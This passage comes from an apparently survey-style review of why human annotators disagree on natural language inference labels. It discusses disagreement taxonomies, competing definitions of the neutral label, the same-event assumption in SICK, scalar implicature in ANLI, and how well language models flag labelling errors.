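Jiang and de Marneffe started instead from the sentences, tagging whatever might have divided the annotators in a sample of 450 MultiNLI pairs. Their ten categories fall into three classes: uncertainty about what a sentence means, gaps in the guidelines, and annotators' habits. A pair can belong to several categories. The table lists the votes in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction.

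| Class | Source | Context → hypothesis | Votes | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning | Word meaning | Technological advances come in waves → advances in electronics do | 82, 17, 1 | 124 |
| Meaning | Implicature (something suggested but not stated) | A park received Corbett's name → it "used to be" named after Corbett | 36, 34, 30 | 24 |
| Meaning | Presupposition (something taken for granted) | "What changed?" → "Nothing changed." | 4, 76, 20 | 12 |
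| Meaning | Probable inference | Sir James nods when someone calls a thing absurd → he thinks it's absurd | 63, 35, 2 | 165 |
| Meaning | Typos and fragments | "profit rather" → "Our profit has not been good." | 3, 90, 7 | 22 |
| Guidelines | Shared reference | Nur Jahan's father was prime minister → her husband was | 24, 45, 31 | 75 |
| Guidelines | Time | People can't change a release date after the release → they can't change it | 90, 8, 2 | 12 |
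| Guidelines | Questions as hypotheses | "do you have small kids" → "Do you have any children?" | 65, 33, 2 | 15 |
| Habits | Accepting small additions | Beds lie empty → beds are empty, "said the report" | 97, 3, 0 | 51 |
| Habits | Relying on shared words | Something sounds convincing when townsfolk say it → they find it convincing | 68, 27, 5 | 8 |

When annotators disagree about meaning, more than one label is often valid. In one MultiNLI pair, a venue has squeezed in about 40,000 people, and the hypothesis is that it doesn't hold many. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. Both labels are reasonable, because 40,000 is a lot of people but may not be many for a stadium.

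Disagreements caused by the guidelines are harder to classify as error or variation. If nobody told annotators whether to assume that two sentences describe the same prime minister, and they disagree for that reason, both labels follow the instructions, but a clearer instruction would make one of them wrong.

Annotators' habits come closest to error, at least by the strict standard, but they can also produce the largest majorities. Annotators accept some additions much more readily than others. A hypothesis that added "said the report" got 97 votes for entailment, one that added "American" to a statement about history got 32, and one that added "all year round" to a statement about hiring windsurfing equipment got seven. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people overlook an addition more easily if it has little to do with the main point of the sentence.

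Annotators can still mostly agree on a pair that has a possible source of disagreement. At least 80 of the 100 annotators agreed on 18% of the pairs tagged for word meaning and on 25% of those with small additions. None of the pairs tagged for presupposition reached that level, but there were only 12. The linguists found no source of disagreement in 11 of the first 400 pairs, and the most common label for those 11 averaged 84 votes.

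Two linguists tagged 110 pairs independently and reached an alpha of 0.69, so they could apply the categories fairly consistently. But nobody had asked the annotators for their reasons, so the linguists were guessing at them.

### What annotators say when asked

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) describes LiveNLI, a dataset for which 48 native English speakers labelled 122 MultiNLI pairs and explained their choices, with at least ten responses per pair. An explanation is "ecologically valid" if the person who wrote it also chose the label. Annotators had previously disagreed on most of the pairs, but 12 had received five matching votes in MultiNLI. Even on those 12, some people chose other labels and gave legitimate reasons.

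The reasons differed considerably from the linguists' guesses. When one researcher sorted the new explanations into the earlier categories, alpha between the two sets of tags was only 0.30. The explanations also showed that annotators often judged different parts of a hypothesis. One context is about pundits who side with George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of his views on the strikes. Some annotators considered whether the following was large, while others accepted that it was and considered whether those views were the reason.

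Jiang and colleagues found such differences in 28 of the 122 pairs. The new category replaced the earlier taxonomy's two categories for annotators' habits. An annotator whose label ignores "said the report" may therefore have read the phrase and decided that the hypothesis is really about the beds. The label would then be a defensible answer to a slightly different question rather than a careless answer.

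Explanations also expose some errors. Jiang and colleagues found six responses, on three pairs, in which the annotator had misread a sentence. All six had labels that differed from the rest. They made up about 0.4% of the study's 1,415 explanations, whereas VariErr's annotators failed to confirm 11% of theirs. Besides coming from different annotators and pairs, the first figure covers only visible misreadings, while VariErr's includes every explanation that its author no longer accepted. An estimated error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how error was defined.

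People can also agree on a label for different reasons. In one LiveNLI pair, the speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. Only the first annotator assumed that both sentences were about the same season. Jiang and colleagues found 16 cases of this kind, in about 13% of the pairs.

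*LiTEx* (2025) reports a much higher figure. In 61% of 1,002 pairs from e-SNLI, the explanations for the one label fell into more than one category of reasoning. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. Crowd workers had written the explanations for labels that the pairs already had, and a trained annotator sorted them into eight categories, six based on the text and two on world knowledge.

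The categories are reliable, with a kappa of 0.86 between two annotators, but some categories differ only slightly. "Tall and short are not the same" counts as reasoning about word meaning, while "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" counts as a logical conflict, though most people would call these the same reason. In LiveNLI, explanations had to focus on different parts of the sentences or make different assumptions to count as different. Its figure of 13% is probably closer to how often people understand a pair differently and still choose the same label.

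*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the LiTEx categories to explanations from four annotators in LiveNLI and four in VariErr. When all four LiveNLI annotators chose the same label, two of their explanations had the same category 62% of the time. When they chose three different labels, the figure was still 54%. In VariErr, it fell from 76% to 50%.

Annotators also favoured different kinds of reasoning. One LiveNLI annotator relied on assumptions about how the world usually works in 54% of their explanations, compared with 16% and 20% for two others. An annotator who habitually looks for missing information will tend to choose neutral where one who fills gaps from experience chooses another label. Such differences are stable, so they don't look like slips, but a consistent habit isn't necessarily a valid reason for choosing a label.

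Fifteen pairs appear in both LiveNLI and VariErr. In one, the context describes an author who starts with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency and what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Three of the four LiveNLI annotators chose contradiction, while three of the four VariErr annotators chose neutral.

Two of the LiveNLI annotators gave nearly the same reason for different labels. One chose neutral because the context has no information on whether the hunches were plausible. The other chose contradiction because "it was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic". That reason supports neutral, since the context can leave out a statement without contradicting it. By this test the second annotator's label is an error, although it was the majority choice. The other two people who chose contradiction gave better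 reasons, for example that an author planning to write about a topic probably knows something about it.

Hong and colleagues conclude that agreement in reasoning predicts agreement on labels better than the reverse. Part of this follows from the categories themselves, since annotators who point out that the context doesn't mention something usually choose neutral.

### How well automatic methods find errors

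Collecting and reviewing explanations for VariErr's 500 pairs took four annotators about 160 hours, so researchers would like software to pick out the suspicious labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested several methods by having each rank VariErr's 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is 100 if the 129 self-rejected labels all come first and about 15 if the order is random.

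| What the ranking is based on | Average precision | Errors among the first 100 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 14.7 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5's scores for the explanations | 17.6 | 21 |
| How poorly a small model learned the label | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4's scores for the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Fewest votes in ChaosNLI | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fewest votes in VariErr | 40.8 | 42 |
| Fewest acceptances by peers | 46.5 | 47 |

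The small model in the third row saw only the sentences and labels. The idea is that a model takes longer to learn a wrong label because it doesn't fit the pattern of the others. Using this method to break ties between labels with equally few votes in VariErr gave the best result, 50.4.

The table also shows that rare labels are often valid. Of the 100 labels with the fewest votes in VariErr, the annotators who had assigned them withdrew 42 and stood by 58. Vote counts help locate errors, but deleting these labels would have removed more valid ones than mistaken ones.

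GPT-4 found almost as many errors in its first 100 choices as the peers did, but 54 of those choices were false alarms. At least 43 of the false alarms were valid labels on pairs with more than one valid label. GPT-4 therefore found disputed pairs but often failed to distinguish the mistaken labels on them from the valid ones.

Zuo and colleagues tried to replace human explanations with model-written ones. Four open models wrote reasons for every label they could justify and then scored those reasons. Before scoring, the models had justified nearly three labels per pair, compared with 1.76 for people. A model that can justify almost any label provides little evidence that a label is valid, so the method depends on the scoring. Llama 3.3 70B had the best average precision, at 26.8, while the two smallest models were close to chance. All four models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

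When Zuo and colleagues removed the model-flagged labels from VariErr's first-round data, small models trained on the rest had higher F1 scores for predicting which labels ChaosNLI's annotators would choose, in all 24 combinations tried. But in 23 of the 24, the predicted vote shares were further from the real ones. Deleting labels may help a model find the main answer while making it worse at estimating how many people disagree.

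Other studies test whether a confident model is right when it contradicts a human label. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels in existing datasets. When models were more than 95% confident in a different label, the human label was wrong in over two thirds of cases. Confident disagreement is therefore a good reason to recheck a label, but replacing labels automatically would introduce many new mistakes.

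Errors are easier to establish where the strict standard applies, because a reviewer can prove that a label is wrong. A second label can be valid only if a sentence is ambiguous. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42.5% of the validation examples in FOLIO, a dataset of reasoning problems with translations into formal logic. These errors include faulty translations as well as wrong NLI labels. Language models helped to select examples for people to recheck, which reduced the work considerably.

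Newer models have the same difficulty as GPT-4 with more open-ended judgments. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling from 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three trained coders and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, and they disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also labelled differently from one another. When a model disagrees with a human label, the reason may therefore be only that the text is hard to classify. Clarifying a vague set of instructions reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models, which suggests that some of the apparent mistakes came from the instructions.

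## What counts as neutral

Entailment and contradiction each make a claim about the hypothesis. Neutral is for everything else, so annotators can choose it for quite different reasons.

| Reason for choosing neutral | Context | Hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The context is silent | There is a little girl running on the beach. | There is a two year old little girl. |
| The hypothesis is likely but not certain | A man is pushing the buttons of a microwave. | One man is powering the microwave. |
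| The sentences may be about different things | A cat is on the bed. | A dog is on the bed. |
| The annotator is unsure | The couple is walking down the aisle. | The couple is walking up the aisle. |

The girl's age is not stated, and more information would settle it. The man is probably turning the microwave on, though he could be setting the clock, so the label depends on how likely a hypothesis must be to count as entailed. For the cat and the dog, annotators need to know whether both sentences describe the same animal. For the couple in the aisle, the label depends on word meaning. Kalouli and colleagues, who discuss this pair and the microwave pair, note that "up the aisle" and "down the aisle" have no clear definition and that some people use them as synonyms. An annotator who doesn't know whether they are opposites may choose neutral because it seems safest.

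Some guidelines deliberately put several of these cases under one label. Under the Hebrew guidelines in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), annotators label a pair neutral if the hypothesis adds a plausible detail that the context doesn't state, or if it could refer to several people in the context. They must not guess which person is meant. A fourth label, "incoherent", is for hypotheses that aren't well-formed Hebrew. Such rules make clear which label to use, but a reader of the finished data can't tell why a pair is neutral.

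Chen and colleagues separated neutral from ambiguous pairs when they labelled 1,143 pairs of claims and evidence sentences. They called a pair neutral if a reader could see that the evidence was irrelevant to the claim, and ambiguous if the label depended on whether both sentences referred to the same thing. They labelled 905 pairs neutral and 135 ambiguous. Three of the researchers labelled a sample independently and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83, so people can apply the distinction consistently, at least when they devised it themselves.

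### The same-event assumption

As with the two sunken boats, the sentences about the cat and the dog contradict each other if they describe the same animal at the same moment, and are neutral otherwise. Chen and colleagues call the assumption that both sentences refer to the same things *reference determinacy*. This assumption can also turn a neutral pair into an entailment. Bowman and colleagues point out that when one sentence mentions New York and the other mentions "the city", the second follows from the first only if the city is New York.

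Annotators who are told to assume a shared scene also have to know what the sentences share, because one bed can hold both animals. Jiang and de Marneffe observe that what the sentences share is not always clear. Kalouli and colleagues tried to write rules for deciding it.

| Context | Hypothesis | Label under their rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A woman is walking. | A man is walking. | contradiction, because the walking is the shared event |
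| The dog is eating a bone. | A cat is playing with a bone. | neutral, because a shared bone isn't enough |
| The man is walking. | The dog is eating. | neutral, because nothing is shared |
| A woman is walking. | A woman is dancing. | neutral in the main text, contradiction in the appendix |

The last row shows that such rules are hard to apply. According to the main text, a woman can walk while dancing, but the appendix treats the two activities as incompatible.

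Williams and colleagues had expected the assumption to cause trouble in MultiNLI, where many contexts are more abstract than photo captions. They doubted that rules about it could be made clear to untrained annotators. But agreement was high, and they concluded that the assumption was not a major issue. That was probably too optimistic, since average agreement can be high even when a problem affects a minority of pairs. Jiang and de Marneffe later studied a set of mostly disputed MultiNLI pairs and traced a sixth of them to shared reference.

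### Labelling SICK again

The effect of leaving the assumption out is easiest to see in SICK, a corpus of almost 10,000 pairs from 2014. Its makers simplified photo captions, generated variants by rule (for example, by adding a negation), and had five crowd workers label each pair. According to *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (Kalouli, Buis and colleagues, 2019), the workers got one example of each label but no strict definitions. Nobody told them that the sentences came from pictures. In one pair, a woman carries a bag in the context but not in the hypothesis. SICK labels the pair neutral, which is reasonable if the sentences describe two different women.

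Other labels make no sense under any reading. If one sentence contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first, but SICK labels some pairs as contradictions in only one direction. *NLI Data and Annotations* (Kalouli, 2020) gives the example of a dog carrying a small stick and a dog carrying a huge one. *MonaLog* (2019) describes earlier corrections to 3,016 SICK pairs, in which researchers changed 409 labels.

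In the 2019 experiment, 12 graduate students labelled 224 randomly chosen SICK pairs in both directions, with three students per direction. They were told to treat the context as a photo caption and to assume that a man in red trousers in one sentence was the same man as in the other. They also wrote a reason for each label and could answer "don't know".

The students agreed 73% of the time. On 24 practice pairs that all 12 labelled, agreement was 93% for entailment, 80% for contradiction and only 63% for neutral. Kalouli and colleagues report a kappa of 0.64 for the main set, which is probably too high. It implies chance agreement of about 25%, which would be right only if the students had used "don't know" as often as each of the other labels. If they rarely used it, chance agreement was at least a third, and kappa was at most about 0.60.

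The students' labels differed from SICK's in 17% of cases. Kalouli and colleagues consider the students more reliable because they had some training and weren't rushing to earn money. But the students had different instructions, so the 17% is not an error rate for SICK. Words with loose definitions, such as "mountain" for a grassy hill, occurred in 37% of the changed cases and 20% of the others. People or events that were hard to match up occurred in 32% and 26%, respectively.

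The written reasons show that the new instructions hadn't solved the problem:

- The context is about two sumo wrestlers fighting, and the hypothesis is that a man is riding a water toy. One reason for contradiction was that "the subjects and activities are completely different". Kalouli and colleagues wanted neutral.
- A girl is getting a tattoo removed from her hand, and the hypothesis is that she is getting a tattoo on her hand. Two students chose contradiction. The third chose neutral because she "could be getting both at the same time".
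- A man is talking on the phone, and the hypothesis is that he is making a phone call. One student chose entailment. Another chose neutral because he might not have started the call, and the third chose contradiction because making a call rules out talking on the phone.

The instructions may even have encouraged the answer about the wrestlers, because they described the context as "everything you know about the world of the picture". A student could easily conclude from this that a picture of two wrestlers contains no water toy.

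The labels also depended on the direction of the inference. All 12 students agreed that a dog sprinting in the water is running in the water. When the question was whether a dog running in the water is sprinting, three quarters chose neutral and the rest chose entailment, some of them because they saw little everyday difference between the two words.

Kalouli, Real and colleagues compared labelling instructions in *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*. Three teams of three students labelled the same 100 pairs from SICK and SNLI. The researchers considered half of the pairs clear and half open to dispute.

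| Instructions | Agreement score, clear pairs | Agreement score, disputable pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI's | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| The improved ones from 2019 | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| A brief description of the labels | 50.8 | 38.9 |

Proper instructions helped, but the improved instructions made almost no difference on the disputable pairs. With three people per team, one unusual student could also account for much of the variation. The team with the least guidance agreed least but rated the task easiest.

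*Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity* (2022) presents a Japanese version of SICK, for which three crowd workers labelled each translated pair using SICK's original definitions. Their agreement (an alpha of 0.65) was no worse than that of the American students, who had better instructions. But the Japanese workers first had to match the researchers' answers on ten test questions, which may have taught them conventions that the definitions leave out.

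Kalouli and colleagues later revised the whole corpus for *Curing the SICK*. They used five logic-based programs to confirm the easier labels and labelled 3,138 pairs by hand. By their strict standard, they changed 1,064 labels and set aside another 112 pairs as ungrammatical or absurd. They put the share of changed pairs at around 9%, but their own counts give 12%. They changed 699 of the labels from neutral to contradiction. In one such pair, a man, a woman and two girls are walking on the beach in the context and sitting on the beach in the hypothesis. Most of the label changes are therefore what one would expect from adding the same-event assumption.

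### True and conflicting neutrals

Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, argue that benchmarks define neutral badly. SNLI and MultiNLI described a neutral hypothesis as one that "might be correct", while ANLI used "neither". An annotator may hesitate to apply "might be correct" to a sentence that has nothing to do with the context, though it fits a guess about the girl's age. "Neither" covers unrelated sentences but is an odd choice for someone who sees good arguments for both entailment and contradiction.

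Nighojkar and colleagues want to give that last case its own label. They distinguish a *true neutral*, where the annotator finds no strong reason for entailment or contradiction, from a *conflicting neutral*, where there are strong reasons for both. One of their SNLI examples depends on whether two embracing people face the same direction. They don't in an ordinary embrace, but they do if one is hugging the other from behind. The original votes produced no majority, so the pair has no gold label.

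*Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (2025) also raises the question of whether neutral means balanced reasons or no decisive evidence, and proposes six categories from absolute contradiction to definite entailment. Finer categories can separate likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, but an annotator with strong reasons on both sides might still end up in the middle, along with one who has no reasons at all.

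SNLI and MultiNLI don't include the voters' reasons, so Nighojkar and colleagues used agreement as a substitute. They counted a pair with a neutral majority as a true neutral if agreement was high and as a conflicting neutral if it was low. Then they trained five small language models to sort pairs into four classes. In three versions, they created the fourth class by splitting one label (entailment, neutral or contradiction) into high-agreement and low-agreement pairs. In another version, they put all low-agreement pairs into a single "disagreement" class, as some earlier studies had done. Every model had its lowest F1 score with the disagreement class.

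This is evidence against lumping all disputed pairs together, but much weaker evidence for two kinds of neutral, because splitting entailment or contradiction also worked better than using a disagreement class. Votes are also a crude substitute for annotators' reasons, because three votes for neutral and two for entailment would make a pair a conflicting neutral even though nobody saw a reason for contradiction. Nighojkar and colleagues accept that the reasons themselves might be a better basis. LiveNLI and VariErr, published since then, include such reasons.

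Nighojkar and colleagues also criticise Uncertain NLI (UNLI), for which annotators rated SNLI hypotheses on a slider from "impossible" to "very likely". The dataset includes only the average of each pair's two or three ratings, so a score of 0.5 could mean that everyone chose the middle or that two people chose opposite ends. Scores for neutral pairs also cover the whole range from 0 to 1, which they take as a sign that annotators didn't know where on the slider neutral belonged.

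| Context | Hypothesis | SNLI votes | UNLI score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A small boy plays in a kiddie pool. | Boy cooling off during the summer. | 4 neutral, 1 contradiction | 0.89 |
| A singer performs on stage. | A singer is on American idol. | 4 neutral, 1 contradiction | 0.01 |
| A woman is sitting on a ledge. | A man sits on a ledge. | 4 contradiction, 1 entailment | 0.88 |

(The contexts are shortened.) The first two scores can be explained more simply as sensible estimates of likelihood, since children mostly use paddling pools in summer and few singers on a stage are on *American Idol*. The neutral label does not record this difference in likelihood. The score for the man on the ledge is much harder to defend.

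Nighojkar and colleagues recommend splitting the neutral label into their two kinds, keeping the pairs that divide annotators, and publishing every annotator's vote. The last recommendation is useful even to someone who rejects the other two, because testing a different definition of neutral requires the votes.

### From impossible to strictly logical

Kalouli and colleagues propose another solution. They think that annotators disagree mainly because some reason strictly and others use common sense, so they would let a pair have several labels and record the standard behind each. Their scale runs from inferences that make no sense to strict logic, with a range of common-sense judgments in between. An annotator picks a point on the scale, decides which label fits by that standard, and places the label there.

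In one of their examples, the context is "A group of people is on a beach" and the hypothesis is that the group is near the sea. The right label is neutral on a strict reading, because lakes have beaches too, and entailment on a common-sense reading. It can't be contradiction, because being on a beach doesn't rule out being near the sea.

A probability would lose this information. If an annotator gives a 50% chance that a man who is painting is also drawing, the annotator may be undecided, or may think that the two words strictly exclude each other but are interchangeable in everyday use. Kalouli and colleagues' scale can show the second view as two labels in two places.

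Kalouli and colleagues tried the scheme on the 3,138 SICK pairs they labelled by hand and gave 307 of them (10%) different strict and common-sense labels. The results don't fit the theory very well. The common-sense range is supposed to allow for differences of opinion, but the annotators' common-sense labels differed on only 15 pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.635 at the strict end, where they expect everyone to agree. The annotators were the paper's authors, and a more varied group might differ more on common sense.

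Nighojkar and colleagues object that the scheme never defines "strictly logical", so it only shifts the problem to that term. The example of the family on the beach supports their objection. Kalouli and colleagues count walking and sitting as a strict contradiction because they assume the same people at the same moment. Under the possible-worlds definition, the pair is neutral, since a second family could be sitting nearby. Even the strict end of the scale therefore depends on a convention that annotators have to be told.

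Kalouli and colleagues took 100 disputed MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and asked ten crowd workers per pair for two labels, one "as a judge" in court and one "as a person on the street". On 38 pairs, the majority chose neutral as a judge and entailment as a person on the street. In one of these, the premise was that the online magazine *Slate* was about to take the last of its three summer weeks off, and the hypothesis was that it wouldn't be published much that summer. In ChaosNLI, 62 annotators had chosen entailment for this pair and 31 neutral. Kalouli and colleagues suggest that the 31 were simply stricter.

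That is plausible, but asking for two labels also encourages people to give two different ones. On 45 of the 100 pairs, the majority gave the same label in both roles. ChaosNLI's annotators had disagreed about those pairs too, so a difference in strictness is probably not the main reason they disagreed. Kalouli and colleagues estimate that their scheme takes one and a half times as long as ordinary labelling.

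### New votes on 225 neutral pairs

Riedler and colleagues collected five new votes for each of the 225 neutral SNLI pairs in their dataset, VariNLI-VE. The instructions defined neutral as not having enough information to decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true or definitely false. Most pairs stayed neutral, but a majority chose entailment for 31 (14%). The rate for SNLI as a whole may be lower. Riedler and colleagues chose a third of the pairs because earlier annotators had judged the hypothesis true of the photo, and hypotheses that turn out to be true are often likely from the caption alone.

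| Votes | Pairs | Average confidence (1 to 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | 105 | 5.39 |
| 4–1 | 68 | 4.94 |
| 3–2 | 39 | 4.67 |
| 3–1–1 | 9 | 4.82 |
| 2–2–1 | 4 | 4.75 |

The confidence ratings suggest that annotators seldom choose neutral just because they are unsure. Confidence was highest on the 105 unanimous pairs, most of which were presumably neutral, and it stayed fairly high on the pairs where annotators disagreed.

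When the same people judged the hypotheses against the photos, disagreement didn't fall overall, but the effect depended on why a pair had been labelled neutral. On 27 pairs, all five annotators agreed on one label for the caption and a different one for the photo, which is what should happen if the caption had left out a fact that the photo shows. In another pair, the caption described a dog playing with a football, and the hypothesis was that the dog is happy. Three annotators chose neutral and two chose entailment, and each kept their answer after seeing the photo. They disagreed about whether playing shows that a dog is happy, which a photo can't settle.

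Sometimes the photo created disagreement. Everyone chose neutral when they had the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog" alone and the hypothesis "A hunter is posing with his dog." With the photo, two people chose contradiction, and one of them explained that the man was shooting, not posing. Another person chose entailment because the man was hunting and the dog was behaving like a hunting dog. The photo had given these annotators evidence about different parts of the hypothesis.

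A few annotators changed their label without changing their reason. One chose neutral for a caption because the people in it "could be in Colorado", then chose contradiction for the photo because "there is no evidence it is Colorado", although both remarks support neutral.

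## Implicature and exhaustive readings of "some", "all" and "only"

A hypothesis can be neutral by the strict standard and still seem to follow, because readers also draw conclusions from what a speaker chose not to say. If someone says "Jo ate some of the cake", listeners usually conclude that Jo didn't eat all of it. The sentence would still be true if Jo had eaten the whole cake, so "Jo didn't eat all of the cake" doesn't follow logically. But an annotator who goes by what people normally mean would label it entailment.

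### How readers get from "some" to "not all"

Linguists call this kind of conclusion a scalar implicature. "Some" and "all" form a scale, and by choosing the weaker word the speaker suggests that the stronger one would be false. The explanation goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that listeners assume speakers are trying to be helpful. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, apply it to the cake. The reasoning has five steps:

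1. The speaker said that Jo ate some of the cake.
2. The speaker could have said "all", which is more informative and just as short.
3. A cooperative speaker makes the most informative statement that they know to be true.
4. The speaker probably knows how much Jo ate.
5. The speaker therefore avoided "all" because it is false.

If the speaker left the party early, step 4 fails. The listener can then conclude only that the speaker doesn't know whether Jo finished the cake.

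An exhaustive reading arises in the same way. Suppose someone asks who came to dinner and gets the answer "Ana and Ben". If Carla had come too, a cooperative speaker would have named her, so the listener concludes that nobody else came. This inference depends on the speaker trying to give a complete answer. In a story about how Ana and Ben met, "Ana and Ben came to dinner" wouldn't suggest that they were the only guests.

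A speaker can take back an implicature, but not a logical consequence, without contradiction. Presuppositions, the things a speaker takes for granted, differ from both because they usually still hold when the sentence is turned into a question or denied.

| What follows from "Jo ate some of the cake" | Type | Can the speaker add that it is false? | Does it still follow from "Did Jo eat some of the cake?" |
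| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jo ate something. | logical consequence | no | no |
| Jo didn't eat all of the cake. | implicature | yes ("In fact, Jo ate all of it.") | no |
| There was a cake. | presupposition | no | yes |

"Only Ana came" presupposes that Ana came and asserts that nobody else did. A speaker can't then add "In fact, Ben came too" without contradiction, because "only" makes explicit what an exhaustive reading of "Ana came" merely suggests.

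### Greg gave "all the information"

In a story from ANLI's third collection round, Greg answers a survey about his living arrangements. The context includes the sentence "He gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing", and the hypothesis is "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing."

The label is entailment on the logical reading of "some", because in the context Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing and therefore gave some of it, assuming there was any. On the pragmatic reading, "some" suggests "not all", so the label is contradiction.

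The writer was aiming for contradiction and explained that Greg gave all of the information, "not some". The model answered entailment, but both verifiers chose contradiction, so the pair entered the development set as a confirmed model error. Nie and colleagues tag it "scalar implicature". A logician would say that only the model was right, but no agreement coefficient could reveal the problem because all three people agreed.

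The everyday standard doesn't obviously support the three people either. ANLI's instructions described a contradiction as "definitely incorrect" given the context. The hypothesis misleadingly describes what Greg did, but a misleading statement can be true. "He gave some of the information, in fact all of it" sounds a little odd, while "He gave none of the information, in fact all of it" makes no sense. But if a friend summed up the story by saying that Greg gave some of the information, plenty of people would reply "No, he gave all of it". The instructions don't specify whether annotators should judge the sentence itself or what someone would normally mean by it.

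Experiments suggest that people don't all read "some" in the same way. Some adults reject "Some elephants are mammals" because all elephants are. Children accept such sentences more often than adults do. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that adults who reject the sentence answer more slowly, and that people reject it less often when they are short of time or have to remember something else. Other researchers dispute this evidence.

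Two matching verifiers are therefore weak evidence of a general consensus. Suppose 60% of careful readers would choose contradiction for a pair like Greg's. The first two verifiers would both choose it 36% of the time (0.6²). Another 29% of the time, they would disagree and a third verifier would confirm the label (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6). Of all the confirmed pairs, 56% would have no dissenting vote, even though 40% of readers would have chosen a different label.

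### When a text names one thing and leaves out others

Exhaustive readings often turn a neutral pair into a contradiction. In one of ANLI's contexts, *The Sound and the Fury* is a film directed by James Franco, based on a novel of the same name by William Faulkner. The hypothesis is "Two Chainz actually wrote The Sound and the Fury." (2 Chainz is an American rapper.)

This is logically neutral, because the context doesn't rule out a co-author. The title could also refer to the film, whose screenwriter the context doesn't name. The gold label is contradiction, which follows from an exhaustive reading. Williams and colleagues explain the label with two of Grice's rules for cooperative speakers, to be relevant and to say as much as the listener needs. If the novel had had several authors, the context should have named them all. Since it names only Faulkner, the reader can infer that nobody else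 wrote the book.

The verifiers may have reached the same label without considering whether the context gave a complete list of authors. "Actually" presents the hypothesis as a correction, which suggests, contrary to the context, that Faulkner did not write the novel. Many readers also know that the novel is decades older than the rapper.

In another ANLI pair, the context defines a melee weapon as any weapon used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons, which work at a distance. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The pair is logically neutral, because the context gives one use for these weapons without excluding others, and a fighter can throw an axe. An exhaustive reading makes hand-to-hand combat their only use, so the hypothesis is false under that reading. The writer and two verifiers chose contradiction, and a third verifier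 chose neutral.

A pair about the Indian politician Kota Ramakrishna Karanth is similar in form but has a different gold label. The context mentions that his younger brother was a noted novelist. The hypothesis is that he has a brother who was a novelist and a politician. An exhaustive reading would make this a contradiction, because the context lists only one profession for the brother. But the writer and two verifiers chose neutral, and the third verifier chose entailment. The writer explained that the brother might have been a politician too.

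| Pair | By logic | By the pragmatic reading | What annotators chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greg's information | entailment | contradiction | contradiction (writer and both verifiers) |
| Faulkner's novel | neutral | contradiction | contradiction (gold label) |
| Melee weapons | neutral | contradiction | contradiction (writer and 2 of 3 verifiers) |
| Karanth's brother | neutral | contradiction | neutral (writer and 2 of 3 verifiers) |

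The different labels are defensible. An encyclopedia article normally names all of a novel's authors, but an article about one man need not list every job his brother had. The passage on weapons also explicitly contrasts them with ranged weapons. Readers seem to judge case by case how complete a text is meant to be. ANLI's label definitions don't cover this, so a model has to learn it from the labels or from how people write in general.

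### Hypotheses with "only"

A hypothesis containing "only" can contradict the context without any exhaustive reading. In one ANLI pair, the context describes the German industrialist Eduard Schulte as one of the first to warn the Allies about the Holocaust, and the hypothesis is that he was the only person to do so. "One of the first" means there were others, so the label is contradiction by both standards, and both verifiers agreed.

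Other hypotheses with "only" are neutral by logic and need an exhaustive reading to become entailments. The table shortens the sentences.

| Context | Hypothesis | By logic | By an exhaustive reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schulte was one of the first to warn the Allies. | He was the only one to warn them. | contradiction | contradiction |
| Linguistics involves form, meaning and language in context. | Form and meaning are its only concerns. | contradiction | contradiction |
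| Topics X, Y and Z belong to a field. | The field has only these three topics. | neutral | entailment |
| Lister pioneered the use of carbolic acid, and Simpson experimented with chloroform. | They were the only ones to use these substances. | neutral | entailment |

The last pair comes from ChaosNLI. In the full context, Joseph Lister used carbolic acid to keep wounds clean, and James Young Simpson tried chloroform as an anaesthetic. The hypothesis is that they were "the only ones to use carbolic acid and chloroform for this purpose". Of the 100 annotators, 65 chose neutral, 21 contradiction and 14 entailment.

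The 65 annotators followed the logic, since the context doesn't mention anyone else. The 14 may have assumed that the context would have named any other users. The same kind of reasoning makes the Faulkner pair a contradiction, but it would make this pair an entailment because this hypothesis says that the list is complete. The 21 had several possible reasons. "Pioneered" suggests that others followed, some readers know that many doctors used chloroform, and "this purpose" combines two purposes. These explanations are guesses, because nobody asked the annotators for their reasons.

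Williams and colleagues' tag for exhaustive readings covers both kinds of pair. They define it as reasoning in which every option the text doesn't mention is impossible, and illustrate it with the field that involves X, Y and Z. They also tag the linguistics pair, though its context mentions a third concern that the hypothesis leaves out, so the contradiction follows directly. They note that tagged pairs often contain "only" but don't have to.

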